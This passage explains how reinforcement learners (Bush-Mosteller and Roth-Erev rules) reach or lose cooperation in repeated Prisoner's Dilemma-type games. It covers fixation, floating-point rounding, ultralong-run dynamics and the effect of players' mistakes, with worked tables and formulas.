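In the baseline game, every round of matching moves multiplies each player's probability of defecting by 1 − l/2. At the balance point, where both cooperate with probability 0.366, that probability is 0.634. To reach at least 0.9 in an unbroken run, the players have to cut it to 0.1 or less. The number of rounds they need is the smallest whole number n for which

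0.634 × (1 − l/2)ⁿ ≤ 0.1

The next table gives n for three learning rates, and also what a single mismatch costs a pair that has already climbed to 0.9.

| Learning rate | Matching rounds needed | Chance of such a run starting now | Probability of cooperating after a mismatch at 0.9 | Matches needed to get back to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 3.6% | 0.45 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 0.12% | 0.675 | 9 |
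| 0.05 | 73 | About one in a million billion | 0.855 | 15 |

The last row makes slow learning look a little worse than it is. A slow pair can become more cooperative without an unbroken run of matches, because a mismatch lowers each player's probability of cooperating by only a twentieth. But when that probability is 0.9, the slow pair needs 15 matches to make up for one mismatch, and players get only between four and five on average before the next mismatch.

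Six is also more than four or five, so the fast pair loses ground on average too. Its advantage is that a lucky run quickly makes defection unlikely. Five matches in a row cut each fast learner's probability of defecting from 0.1 to 0.024, but a slow learner's only to 0.088. When both players cooperate with probability 0.9, the chance that neither ever defects again is 44% at a learning rate of 0.5 and about 0.03% at 0.05. The slow pair would have to reach a cooperation probability of 0.99 to match the fast pair's chance at 0.9.

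In Macy and Flache's simulations with a learning rate of 0.05 and an aspiration level of 2, mean cooperation after 1,000 rounds did not differ from the self-correcting level, at which learners cooperate a little over a third of the time. Izquierdo and colleagues proved that these learners eventually escape that level, but this can take millions of rounds, so someone who stopped after 1,000 would wrongly conclude that they never improve.

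At the other extreme, Macy, Benard and Flache (2017) point out in *Learning* that a learning rate near 1 turns the Bush-Mosteller rule into something close to "win-stay, lose-shift". Rapoport and Chammah's simpletons behave this way, and they don't need luck to reach cooperation.

The learning rate also matters in Q-learning, where players keep a running estimate of each action's value. Dolgopolov proves that the learning rate and the payoffs together determine whether these players learn to cooperate or defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

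But fast learners react strongly to single events, so a player who learns to cooperate after a few good rounds can unlearn it just as quickly after a bad one. The ideal learner would take large steps while things are going badly and small ones once they are going well. A Bush-Mosteller learner can't do this because her learning rate never changes. Another well-known learning rule produces roughly this pattern, although it was designed for a different purpose.

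### Learning by adding up payoffs

In *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, Roth and Erev (1995) looked for simple models that could track how people's behaviour changes over the course of an experiment. They studied three games with similar theoretical solutions. As people gained experience, they approached the predicted equilibrium in only two of the games. The learning models tracked the observed behaviour well.

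In the Roth-Erev rule, each player has a propensity for each action, which is the sum of all the payoffs she has ever received from it. She chooses each action with a probability equal to its share of the total. If q(C) and q(D) are her propensities to cooperate and to defect, then

probability of cooperating = q(C) / (q(C) + q(D))

The rule follows the law of effect, because actions with high payoffs become more likely. It also follows what psychologists call the power law of practice, which is that people tend to learn quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Learning slows because each payoff is added to a running total, and a payoff of 1 makes a large difference to a total of 10 but hardly any to a total of 1,000. *Reinforcement learning and the power law of practice* names these two laws as the main elements of the version that Erev and Roth published in 1998.

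Learning can slow down too much. Suppose a player in the baseline game has defected 100 times for a payoff of 1 each, and then cooperates once and receives 3. Ignoring her small initial propensities, she will cooperate in the next round with probability 3/103, or about 3%, even though cooperating earned her three times as much as defecting ever did. Macy and colleagues note that the basic rule tends to lock players into whatever they happened to do often enough early on. Roth and Erev therefore added forgetting, which keeps the propensities small compared with recent payoffs. If a tenth of every propensity faded in each round, her propensity to defect would level off at about 10, and a single payoff of 3 from cooperating would raise her probability of cooperating to about 25%.

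Roth and Erev estimated one set of parameters from many different experiments and concluded that such models may often predict behaviour better than models of forward-looking players. This supports the rule, but little of the evidence comes from social dilemmas.

The original rule also prevents stochastic collusion as Macy had described it, because Roth and Erev set the reference point at the lowest possible payoff, so no payoff counts as a disappointment. In the baseline game, two players who both defect receive 1 each, which strengthens their habit of defecting instead of pushing them to try something else.

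### Slow after success, quick after failure

Flache and Macy compared the two rules in *Stochastic collusion and the power law of learning* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2002). For the comparison, they needed both rules to respond to the same rewards and punishments. If a Roth-Erev learner adds up stimuli instead of raw payoffs, a disappointing outcome reduces the propensity for the action that led to it.

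A little algebra shows how this affects the speed of learning. Let Q be the sum of a player's two propensities, p the probability of the action she has just taken, and s the stimulus. Then

change in p = (1 − p) × s / (Q + s)

For a positive stimulus, this has the same form as the Bush-Mosteller rule, but with 1/(Q + s) in place of the constant learning rate. Rewards increase Q, which makes the next step smaller, and punishments do the opposite.

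In the baseline game, mutual cooperation is a stimulus of +0.5 and mutual defection one of −0.5. If a player starts with a propensity of 2 for each action, four rounds of mutual cooperation raise her probability of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.667, in steps that shrink from 0.056 to 0.030. Four rounds of mutual defection raise it from 0.5 to 1, in steps that grow from 0.071 to 0.2. The two sequences would have the same effect on a Bush-Mosteller learner.

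Flache and Macy named this pattern the power law of learning, a "curious but plausible tendency for learning to diminish with success and intensify with failure", and also call it fixation. It is easy to confuse with the power law of practice. In Roth and Erev's original rule, every payoff is either a reward or neutral, so more practice means more accumulated reward and the two laws make the same prediction. Their predictions differ once some outcomes are punishments. After 50 disappointing rounds, the law of practice implies that a player will hardly change her behavior, while the law of learning implies that she will change it at the slightest prompting.

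Bush-Mosteller learning and fixation make opposite predictions about the effect of a single punishment after many rewards. The next table shows the probability of cooperating just before and just after such a punishment, for a Bush-Mosteller learner with a learning rate of 0.5 and a Roth-Erev learner with starting propensities of 2. Both start with a 50% chance of cooperating, go through some number of rounds of mutual cooperation, and then cooperate once with a defector.

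| Rounds of mutual cooperation first | Bush-Mosteller | Drop | Roth-Erev | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 → 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.88 → 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.69 → 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.998 → 0.499 | 0.50 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.01 |

A punishment removes a fixed fraction of a Bush-Mosteller learner's habit, so she loses more when the habit is stronger. In the Roth-Erev model, a bad round has less effect as the learner accumulates good ones.

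In this way, fixation protects cooperation from an occasional defection. The defection also affects the player who defected, because her payoff of 4 makes her more likely to defect again. After 20 rounds of mutual cooperation, that payoff lowers her probability of cooperating from 0.86 to 0.80 under the Roth-Erev rule, and from 0.998 to 0.499 under the Bush-Mosteller rule. The probability that both players cooperate in the next round is about 68% for the Roth-Erev pair, only slightly below the 73% before the defection. For the Bush-Mosteller pair, it falls from over 99% to 25%.

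The Roth-Erev pair is more resilient but slips more often. After 20 good rounds, each player still defects about one time in seven, because the rewards that make her habit of cooperating hard to break also make it slow to form. Each slip does less damage, but a successful one also adds to the propensity to defect, so in this example fixation delays the decline of cooperation without ruling it out.

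### A model that contains both rules

To find out how much fixation matters, Flache and Macy built a general reinforcement learning model with a fixation parameter, f. At f = 0 the model is the Bush-Mosteller rule, and past rewards and punishments don't affect how fast a player learns. At f = 1 it is a smoothed version of the Roth-Erev rule. Values in between give partial fixation.

The plain rule needs smoothing once punishments are possible. In the example above, four rounds of mutual defection brought the propensity to defect to exactly zero. A slightly harsher punishment would have made it negative, and the formula would then give a probability of cooperating above 1.

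The original rules differ in both fixation and reference points, so if one produced more cooperation than the other, it would be hard to know which difference was responsible. With a single model, Flache and Macy could hold the game, the aspiration level and the basic learning rate constant and switch fixation on or off. They did this for all three social dilemmas in a factorial experiment, which combines the different settings of each factor.

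With a learning rate of 0.5, fixation reversed the effect of aspirations:

- At an aspiration level of 1.05, setting f to 0.5 reduced the lock-in rate to 0 in all three games. Without fixation, every pair in the Stag Hunt and most pairs in Chicken had locked in.
- At an aspiration level of 2.95, it raised the lock-in rate to 0.997 in two of the games and 0.932 in the other. Without fixation, no pair in the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken had locked in, and about two thirds had in the Stag Hunt.

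The average stimulus helps to explain this. When inexperienced players choose at random, each of the four payoffs is equally likely in every game, and at an aspiration level of 1.05 the stimuli average +0.32 a round. Players are therefore mostly pleased from the start, and fixation slows their learning before they have learned to cooperate. If a Roth-Erev learner's propensities total 4 at the start, they total about 12 after 25 such rounds, and each outcome then changes her choice probabilities only about a third as much as it did at first. Even pairs that are moving toward cooperation, as many in the Stag Hunt would be, may be learning too slowly to reach it before the simulation ends.

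At an aspiration level of 2.95, the average is −0.32. Players are mostly disappointed, so they learn faster and faster and need fewer matching moves to reach mutual cooperation. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken still barely satisfies them, but they can reach it in such large steps that they need little further habit-building.

The effect of fixation is most striking when the basic learning rate is low. At a rate of 0.05 with high aspirations, fixation made escape from the self-correcting equilibrium almost certain, because repeated disappointment speeds up learning in players who started slowly. At low aspirations, fixation had the opposite effect, and the lock-in rate in the Stag Hunt fell from 0.21 to zero.

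With fixation, learners with the highest aspirations do very well, as long as mutual cooperation still satisfies them. The earlier finding that moderate aspirations are best therefore applies to Bush-Mosteller learners, but may not hold for learners in general.

The main conclusion still holds, because both rules predict stochastic collusion. They differ only in which players they predict will achieve it and how soon. Simulations can't easily show which rule is right, since either can be programmed and neither is obviously closer to how people learn.

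### Which way do people learn?

Flache and Macy proposed testing fixation with human subjects, but nobody seems to have published such a test. Macy and colleagues discussed the two rules again in 2017, including how accumulated payoffs reduce the effect of new ones, but they still based their comparison on the models themselves.

The closest evidence comes from *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games* (Bereby-Meyer and Roth, 2006), an experiment with unreliable payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Psychologists have long known that people and animals learn more slowly when an action is rewarded only some of the time. Bereby-Meyer and Roth used this effect to slow learning without changing the average payoff of each choice.

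Some participants received fixed payoffs: 17.5 cents for defecting on a cooperator, 10.5 cents for mutual cooperation, 7.5 cents for mutual defection and half a cent for cooperating with a defector. For others, the same numbers were percentage chances of winning a dollar, so mutual cooperation gave each player a 10.5% chance of a dollar and otherwise nothing. Everyone could see what the other player had done.

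When participants changed partners after every round, they learned to defect. Noise slowed this learning and so prolonged cooperation, which fell to about 10% within 20 rounds with fixed payoffs but took 180 rounds to fall that far with lotteries.

The result changed when 198 participants played 20 games of ten rounds each, keeping the same partner within a game. With fixed payoffs, cooperation in the opening round rose from 61% in the first game to 93% in the last. With lotteries it rose from 40% to 48%, a change that could easily be chance. The gap remained when Bereby-Meyer and Roth compared only groups that had started at 50%, so the lottery groups' lower start doesn't explain it. They argue that slow learners in a repeated game slow each other down further, because cooperating earns a player less when her partner is slow to learn to cooperate.

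This fits the idea of coordination complexity, in which slower learners find it much harder to reach cooperation together. Noise slowed the players down, but it also meant that someone who had just cooperated with a cooperator won nothing about nine times out of ten. If winning nothing disappoints her, mutual cooperation usually punishes her, and a Bush-Mosteller learner would find it hard to settle there at any learning rate.

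The participants reacted to their luck. After both players had cooperated, those who won their lottery cooperated again 83% of the time, and those who lost did so 68% of the time. In a control group, participants had fixed payoffs and saw lottery results that didn't affect their earnings. Their rates were 87% and 85%, so participants in the main group were responding to winning or losing money, not just to seeing a random event.

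The partner's move mattered more. Among participants who had cooperated and won, 83% cooperated again if their partner had also cooperated, but only 57% did if the partner had defected. A learner who attended only to her own payoff would have treated the two cases alike. Bereby-Meyer and Roth conclude that people in the repeated game with fixed payoffs were learning strategies that respond to the other player, such as returning cooperation, and not just single moves.

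A test of fixation requires separating players by how many good rounds they have had, and none of these figures does that. A direct test could pair people with a programmed partner that cooperates for either 5 or 50 rounds and then defects once. The Bush-Mosteller rule predicts that the defection will reduce people's cooperation at least as much after 50 good rounds as after 5, while fixation predicts a much smaller reduction after 50.

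Such an experiment would have to conceal that there is a partner. People who know that a partner has cooperated 50 times might well forgive one defection as a mistake. They would then behave as fixation predicts, but because of what they had concluded about the partner. Participants who saw only their own choices and payoffs could not reason this way, so a muted reaction to one bad round would be much better evidence that success slows learning.

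## Transient and eventual behaviour, 2007 to 2008

In some of Macy and Flache's simulations, every pair of learners locked into mutual cooperation. Yet under the Bush-Mosteller rule, a player who starts out unsure of her choice never becomes certain of it, so she could still defect after any finite number of rounds. Izquierdo and colleagues studied the model because of this contradiction. It arises partly from how computers store numbers and partly from the difference between what learners do for a long time and what they do eventually.

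### How a computer handles a number close to 1

Most programs store fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a scale and a fixed number of digits, usually 53 binary digits or about 16 decimal ones. If two players in the baseline game start with probabilities of 1/2 and a learning rate of 0.5, one match takes them to 5/8, a second to 23/32 and a third to 101/128. Each match adds two places to the binary fraction and each mismatch adds one, so the exact probability never returns to an earlier value. After a few dozen rounds, the computer usually has to round it.

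Rounding matters most when the probability of cooperating is near 1. The numbers that the computer can store just below 1 are 2⁻⁵³ apart. During a run of mutual cooperation, each step moves the probability a quarter of the remaining distance to 1, so the steps eventually become smaller than these gaps. When the probability reaches 1 − 2⁻⁵², the next step is half a gap and the computer rounds it away, so further mutual cooperation leaves the probability unchanged.

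In *Is Your Model Susceptible to Floating-Point Errors?*, Izquierdo and Polhill (2006) tested whether this affects the results. They programmed the baseline game twice, once with floating-point numbers and once with exact fractions, and ran each version 1,000 times for 2,000 rounds. Every floating-point run ended at 1 − 2⁻⁵². All two million decisions by each player were the same in both versions.

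Rounding therefore lets the learners stop at a value where the rule would keep them moving, but that value is very close to the one exact learners approach. At 1 − 2⁻⁵², a pair would play about two million billion rounds on average before either player defected. In other programs the stored number may round up to exactly 1, and then neither player can ever defect and the simulation no longer follows the rule.

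Other models are more sensitive. Izquierdo and Polhill also examined Robert Axelrod's model of how social norms survive. Dividing every payoff in that model by 10 should make no difference, but the two runs gave different results in 999 out of 1,000 pairs. The program compares each agent's score with a cut-off, and an error in the last digit can put an agent on the wrong side. A Bush-Mosteller learner draws a random number and cooperates if it is below her probability of cooperating, so a tiny error in that probability changes her choice only if the draw falls between the correct value and the slightly wrong one. Although individual runs of Axelrod's model differed, the norm collapsed in about the same share of them.

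### What "lock-in" can mean

No pair ever becomes certain to cooperate, so a researcher who counts locked-in pairs needs another criterion. A natural one is the chance that neither player will ever defect again.

Suppose both players in the baseline game cooperate with probability x. The chance that both cooperate in the next round is x². If they do, each player's probability of defecting, 1 − x, shrinks by a factor of 1 − l/2, and it does so again after every further round of mutual cooperation. The chance that they cooperate forever is the product of the chances for all the rounds:

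chance of endless cooperation = product over n = 0, 1, 2, ... of [1 − (1 − x)(1 − l/2)ⁿ]²

For x = 0.9 and l = 0.5, the first four factors are 0.81, 0.86, 0.89 and 0.92. Their running products are 0.81, 0.69, 0.62 and 0.57, and the product levels off at about 0.44 as more factors are included. The first 20 factors give this limit to within 0.3%, according to an error bound for which Izquierdo and colleagues thank the economist Jörgen Weibull.

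Infinitely many factors below 1 can multiply to more than zero here because each player's risk of defection falls by a quarter after each success, from 0.1 to 0.075 to 0.056 and so on. All the risks together add up to only 0.4 for each player. If the risk stayed the same, even at 0.01 per round, a player would be certain to defect sooner or later, and the product would be zero.

The next table applies the formula to other cases.

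| Each player's probability of cooperating | l = 0.5 | l = 0.25 | l = 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.008% | Less than one in a million billion |
| 0.9 | 44% | 19% | 0.14% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

A fixed cut-off is therefore less reliable for slow learners than for fast ones. If a researcher counted every pair above 0.99 as locked in, she would misclassify 8% of the fast pairs at that level and almost half of the slow ones. Slow learners would have to reach about 0.999 to be as likely to lock in as fast learners at 0.99.

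The criterion also affects how soon a pair counts as settled. A program could count a pair as settled only when the stored probability has stopped changing. A pair that starts at 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.5 needs about 120 matches in a row to reach that point, nearly half of the 250 rounds that Macy and Flache allowed. If they counted this way, some pairs they recorded as unsettled had already begun to cooperate for good.

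### Likely to rise, but falling on average

Izquierdo and colleagues found another puzzle when they mapped how the players' probabilities of cooperating change in the baseline game at a learning rate of 0.5. When both players are more likely to cooperate than to defect, their most likely step is towards full cooperation, but their average step is away from it, however close their probabilities are to 1.

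| Each player's probability of cooperating | Chance of a rise | Size of the rise | Chance of a fall | Size of the fall | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 82% | 0.025 | 18% | 0.45 | −0.06 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 0.0025 | 2% | 0.495 | −0.007 |
| 0.999 | 99.8% | 0.00025 | 0.2% | 0.4995 | −0.0007 |

As the players' probabilities of cooperating approach 1, defections become rarer and the upward steps shrink in proportion, but a defection still halves both probabilities. The average loss from defection therefore stays about four times as large as the average gain from cooperation, however close to 1 the probabilities get.

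This doesn't stop pairs from reaching lasting cooperation, because the average combines two groups. At 0.99, about 92 pairs in 100 will never defect again. The other eight will eventually fall to about a half, which pulls the average down. When their probabilities drop below the balance point of 0.366, the average step is upward, so they get another chance to reach lasting cooperation. As more pairs settle near 1, where the average loss is tiny, the gains of the remaining pairs outweigh that loss, and average cooperation across all pairs rises.

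### Medium, long and ultralong runs

To describe how the learners' behaviour changes over time, Izquierdo and colleagues borrowed three terms from the economists Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson:

- In the medium run, the players move from their starting point towards some equilibrium.
- In the long run, they linger near the first equilibrium they reach.
- The ultralong run is long enough for their eventual behaviour to show.

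These periods are easy to tell apart when learning is slow, but hard to tell apart at a learning rate of 0.5, because a pair may leave the balance point almost immediately after reaching it.

In the medium run, slow learners behave almost predictably. Each round changes their probabilities so little that they play many rounds before they have moved far, and good and bad luck largely cancel out over those rounds. What remains is the average change. For two equal learners in the baseline game, the formula for that change becomes a differential equation:

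dp/dt = ½(1 − p)(1 − 2p − 2p²), where t = l × number of rounds

The learning rate appears only in t, so slower learners follow the same path but take longer. A pair that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.5 at t = 2.3 and to 0.4 at t = 3.6. Reaching those two levels takes about 37 and 58 rounds at a learning rate of 1/16, and about 146 and 233 rounds at 1/64.

Izquierdo (2008) proves in *Advancing Learning and Evolutionary Game Theory with an Application to Social Dilemmas* that actual pairs stay close to this path when they learn slowly enough. Their scatter around it is proportional to the square root of the learning rate, so quartering the rate halves the scatter. Near the balance point, the standard deviation is about 0.06 at a learning rate of 1/16 and 0.03 at 1/64. A pair learning at the slower rate would therefore rarely move outside the range 0.3 to 0.43.

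*Expected Motion in 2x2 Symmetric Games Played by Reinforcement Learners* (Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2008) shows this average motion in an interactive diagram, with an arrow for each combination of the two players' probabilities. The arrows describe early behaviour best, especially when players learn slowly.

How slowly the players must learn for the equation to predict their behaviour depends on where they start. At a learning rate of 1/16, the equation predicts that a pair starting with a cooperation probability of 0.99 will fall to 0.4 after about 85 rounds. But 53% of such pairs never defect and end up close to 1. At a learning rate of 0.001, almost every pair would fall as the equation predicts.

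In the long run, slow learners stay near the balance point, which is the self-correcting equilibrium. Izquierdo's theorem also covers this period. For any chosen distance from the balance point, however small, players with a low enough learning rate spend nearly all their rounds within that distance once they have had time to arrive.

The differential equation wrongly predicts that the learners stay there forever. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2007), in *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games*, showed that the equation can't in general describe the eventual behaviour of Bush-Mosteller learners, and contrasted this with other learning models. Under the Roth-Erev rule, for example, the learners' steps eventually become so small that no run of luck is likely to carry them far from the path of the average. Bush-Mosteller learners' steps don't shrink over time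 in this way. A run of matches can move them out as easily in round one million as in round 100, so eventually a long enough run will occur.

### Where the learners end up

Izquierdo and colleagues proved how these learners eventually behave in any game with two players and two choices. Their theorems assume that aspiration levels are fixed and never equal to a payoff. The eventual behaviour then depends on the maximin, which is 1 in the baseline game.

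| Aspiration levels | Does any outcome satisfy both players? | What happens eventually | Example in the baseline game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below the maximin | Always | The players converge to a self-reinforcing equilibrium | A = 0.5: both cooperate or both defect |
| Both above the maximin | Yes | The players converge to a self-reinforcing equilibrium | A = 2: both cooperate |
| Both above the maximin | No | The players never settle | A = 3.5: both keep mixing |

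In the cases where the players converge, they do so with probability 1. If there are several self-reinforcing equilibria and both players start out unsure, they could end up at any of them, and their starting probabilities affect the odds. In the case where they never settle, the spread of probabilities across many pairs after a very long time is the same whether the pairs began as cooperators or defectors.

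The proof uses M. F. Norman's 1968 theory of "distance-diminishing" models. If two pairs of players start with different probabilities but go through the same outcomes, every round brings the two pairs' probabilities closer together. In the baseline game at a learning rate of 0.5, less than 6% of the difference is left after ten rounds. The starting point can then affect the players only through the outcomes it made more likely early on.

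For two equal learners in this game, a simpler argument shows why they must end up cooperating:

1. Whatever their current probability of cooperating, their moves match in the next round with a chance of at least one half. The chance of three matches in a row is therefore at least one in eight.
2. Three matches raise the probability to at least 1 − 0.75³, or 0.578.
3. From there, the formula for endless cooperation gives a chance of at least 2%.
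4. So from any position at all, the players have at least one chance in 400 of starting a run that takes them to cooperation for good. If the run breaks, they are in some new position, and the same minimum applies.

Learners with at least a 1 in 400 chance of escaping on each try are certain to escape eventually. Slower learners have a far smaller minimum chance, but it is still above zero, so they are also certain to escape, though it takes them longer.

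If the theorems' conditions are not met, players may never reach mutual cooperation, even when it would satisfy them both. Suppose one player in the baseline game aspires to 0.5 and the other to 2, so that their aspirations lie on opposite sides of the maximin. Defecting always satisfies the first player, so she may defect forever. The second player is then disappointed in every round and keeps switching actions.

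The other assumption excludes cases such as an aspiration level of exactly 1. Two players who are certain to defect would then keep defecting without being satisfied, because their payoff would equal their aspiration level and so would not change their behaviour.

The theorems also extend to a finite population in which two players are drawn at random each round. If everyone's aspiration level lies between the maximin and R, all the members eventually cooperate. Izquierdo adds that this takes longer in larger populations, so the result offers little practical reassurance about large groups.

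Izquierdo proves that if a self-reinforcing equilibrium is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, it is unstable under the differential equation that describes the average drift. Mutual cooperation in the baseline game is unstable in this sense, because a player who tries defecting does better and becomes more likely to defect again. Slow learners therefore spend a very long time away from the outcome where they will finally settle.

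An outcome that satisfies both players is stable under the equation if any player who departs from it loses by doing so, and at least one such departure leaves the other player satisfied. With an aspiration level of 0.5, mutual defection in the baseline game fits this description. A player who tries cooperating gets 0 and regrets it, while her partner gets 4 and becomes even fonder of defecting. Izquierdo draws the general lesson that the stability of an outcome depends on what a departure does to the player who stays put, as well as to the one who leaves. (That lesson becomes more important once players make mistakes.)

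### Two million rounds at 37%

The time it takes to reach the ultralong run depends strongly on the learning rate. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated the baseline game 1,000 times at each of several rates, with both players' probabilities starting at 0.5, and plotted the spread of those probabilities after different numbers of rounds.

| Learning rate | Rounds played | Where the pairs were |
|---|---|---|
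| 0.5 | 512 | Nearly all almost certain to cooperate |
| 1/16 | 2,097,152 | Still clustered around 0.37 |

The theorem applies to both rows. With probability 1, the slow pairs will also end up cooperating, but this requires a chain of matching moves so improbable that it didn't occur in two million rounds. Two neighbours who dealt with each other once a day would need more than 5,000 years to play that many.

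Macy and Flache had reported that 66% of pairs with the same settings as the fast ones locked in within 250 rounds. Nearly all such pairs locked in within 500 rounds, although the two teams may have used different criteria for lock-in.

With slow learning, the choice of stopping point can even reverse the conclusion. Take a pair that starts at 0.9 with a learning rate of 1/16:

- After five rounds, each player still cooperates with a probability of about 0.86, and the pair looks cooperative.
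- After 60 rounds, the probability is about 0.4, and cooperation seems to be breaking down.
- After two million rounds, it is probably still near 0.37, and the pair appears to have settled into mediocre results for good.
- Eventually, both players cooperate almost without fail.

Each of these descriptions of the model is accurate. Someone who ran the usual check, extending the simulation from 1,000 rounds to a million, would find cooperation at the same level and might reasonably take it for the final result. Only the proof shows otherwise, but the proof alone would be just as misleading because it doesn't establish how long the players take to reach the final result.

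For this reason, a simulation's length is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the learning rate. Multiplying the number of rounds by the learning rate gives t, which shows how far slow learners have moved along their path. At a learning rate of 1/16, 200 rounds give a t of 12.5, more than enough for a pair to move from 0.9 to the balance point. At a learning rate of 0.001, t is only 0.2, and the same pair would hardly have moved. Laboratory experiments have the same problem, and nobody knows the participants' learning rates in advance.

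Izquierdo argues that the last period is probably not the most relevant to real life, because social systems keep adapting and reorganising before their eventual behaviour can appear. Partners leave, payoffs change and people revise what they hope for. If Izquierdo is right, stochastic collusion is realistic mainly for learners who take large steps. Small-step learners will also collude in the end, but only if the game stays the same for far longer than most relationships last.

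## What mistakes do to learned cooperation, 2007 to 2008

The proofs that Bush-Mosteller learners settle into cooperation assume that players always do what they choose. Real players sometimes misread a message or press the wrong button, so even a habitual cooperator may defect by accident. Game theorists call this a trembling hand, after a 1975 paper by the economist Reinhard Selten. Izquierdo and colleagues added such mistakes to the model to see whether learned cooperation would last.

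### Why no pair can settle for good

In the modified model, each player chooses as before but then does the opposite with a small probability ε. The number that learning adjusts is now only a propensity to cooperate. With a propensity p, a player actually cooperates with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Even at p = 1 she defects with probability ε. She learns from what she did, not from what she meant to do.

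Suppose both players in the baseline game have a propensity to cooperate of exactly 1, and one of them defects by mistake. She receives 4, so her propensity to defect rises from 0 to l, the learning rate. Her partner receives 0 for cooperating, so his propensity to cooperate falls from 1 to 1 − l. A single mistake therefore moves both players out of mutual cooperation, which was an absorbing state when players made no mistakes.

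A state could still be absorbing if each player had one action that always satisfied her and another that always disappointed her, because a slip would then only strengthen her habit. This can't happen in a social dilemma, because her aspiration level would have to lie below every payoff from one action and above every payoff from the other. The worst payoff from either action, which comes from meeting a defector, is always lower than the best payoff from the other action, which comes from meeting a cooperator.

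Mistakes also erase the influence of the starting point. Without them, two players with an aspiration level of 0.5 who are certain to defect will defect forever, and two who are certain to cooperate will cooperate forever. When players can make mistakes, every outcome is possible in every round, so any pair can follow the same path as any other. Izquierdo and colleagues proved in 2007 that the process is ergodic, which means that after enough rounds, a pair's starting point no longer affects the probability of finding it in any given state.

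Mutual cooperation still draws players in when mistakes are rare. If the error rate ε is 0.001 and both players' propensities to cooperate are close to 1, both cooperate in about 998 of every 1,000 rounds, and each of those rounds makes them more likely to cooperate again. Izquierdo and colleagues ran the baseline game at a learning rate of 0.25 for a million rounds, long enough for the distribution of propensities to stop changing. More pairs ended close to full cooperation when mistakes were rarer.

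### One slip in 500 rounds

With ε at 0.001, two settled cooperators go about 500 rounds on average before one of them slips. How quickly they recover depends on the learning rate. At 0.5, cooperation broke down from time to time in the simulations but soon returned. At 0.25, the pair usually needed a great many rounds to recover and spent much longer around the balance point of 0.37.

Slower learners react less to a slip, but they also repair the damage more slowly, as the next table shows. The table leaves out any further slips.

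| Learning rate | Each player's propensity to cooperate after one slip | Chance that their moves match in every later round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.0% |
| 1/16 | 0.94 | 1.8% |

A slip raises each player's propensity to defect from 0 to l, and every later match removes a fraction l/2 of what is left. If all the later moves matched, these propensities would add up to l ÷ (l/2) = 2 for each player, whatever the learning rate. For slow learners close to full cooperation, one mismatch therefore leads on average to about four more, and each of those can lead to others, so nearly every slip ends in a breakdown.

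The learning rates differ much more in how soon a broken pair recovers. At a rate of 0.5, a lasting run of cooperation begins on average about 150 rounds after the slip, so the pair spends roughly three quarters of its time in stable cooperation. If slips were ten times rarer, the share would be about 97%. At a rate of 0.25, an unbroken run of matches from the balance point to a propensity of 0.9 is about 30 times less likely than at 0.5. At 1/16, simulated pairs had not left the balance point after two million rounds even without mistakes, so with a slip every 500 rounds they would hardly ever be in stable cooperation.

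Frequent mistakes damage cooperation at any learning rate. If each player has a 10% chance of making a mistake (ε = 0.1), two players with a propensity of 1 to cooperate both do so in 81% of rounds. They complete ten rounds without a mistake about 12% of the time, so they rarely have the long runs of mutual cooperation that make it a firm habit.

### When mutual defection is also satisfying

In the baseline game, where the aspiration level is 2, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players, so a pair whose cooperation breaks down has no other stable outcome to settle into. If the aspiration level falls to 0.5, mutual defection satisfies both players too, and mistakes can determine which of the two habits lasts.

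Izquierdo and colleagues simulated this game 10,000 times at a learning rate of 0.5, with both players starting at 0.9. Without mistakes, about 70% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation and 30% in mutual defection. The chance that neither player ever defects is about 56%, so most of the pairs that ended in cooperation had never defected. When players made even rare mistakes, average cooperation fell towards zero as play went on.

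The stimuli at this aspiration level are +1 for T, +0.71 for R, +0.14 for P and −0.14 for S. The next table shows how slips affect each player's propensity to cooperate.

| Before the slip | After one player slips | After both slip in the same round |
|---|---|---|
| Both certain to cooperate | 0.5 for the player who slipped, 0.93 for her partner | 0.93 for both |
| Both certain to defect | 0 for both | 0.36 for both |

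A player who defects by mistake against a cooperator gets the highest payoff in the game and partly learns to defect. Some pairs recover, and about 15% return immediately to cooperating and continue forever if neither player makes another mistake. Other pairs end up defecting.

When two players habitually defect, one of them cooperating by mistake does not weaken the habit. They can leave it only if both make this mistake in the same round, so that each gets 3 for cooperating. Even then, fewer than one such pair in 100 would keep cooperating without interruption.

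At an error rate of 0.001, one of two settled cooperators makes a mistake about once in 500 rounds, but two settled defectors make mistakes in the same round only about once in a million rounds. If mistakes become ten times rarer, spells of cooperation last about ten times longer and spells of defection about a hundred times longer. Cooperation therefore takes up a shrinking share of the time as the error rate approaches zero.

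An outcome is stochastically stable if the share of time players spend near it doesn't shrink to zero as the chance of a mistake does. By this standard, mutual defection appears to be the only stable outcome here, although most of these pairs end up cooperating when they make no mistakes at all. In the baseline game, by contrast, players cooperate more of the time as mistakes become rarer, because mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies them both.

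But stochastic stability describes very long periods. If each player slips once in a million rounds, a pair that plays 10,000 rounds has only a 2% chance of a slip. For such a pair, the error-free model's 70% and 30% are the better forecast.

### Where Nash equilibrium comes back

Mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so its success here may seem to support the standard theory. Izquierdo's theorem about the average drift partly explains the connection. A self-reinforcing outcome is unstable if it is not a Nash equilibrium. If it is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a player who departs from it alone always loses, it is stable as long as at least one such departure leaves the other player satisfied.

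In the baseline game, suppose one player always cooperates and the other defects with a small probability x. Then:

expected change in x = x(1 − x) × l × (stimulus from T − stimulus from R)

The difference in brackets is 1 − 0.5, so x grows on average. The same happens whenever the payoff from departing exceeds the payoff from staying.

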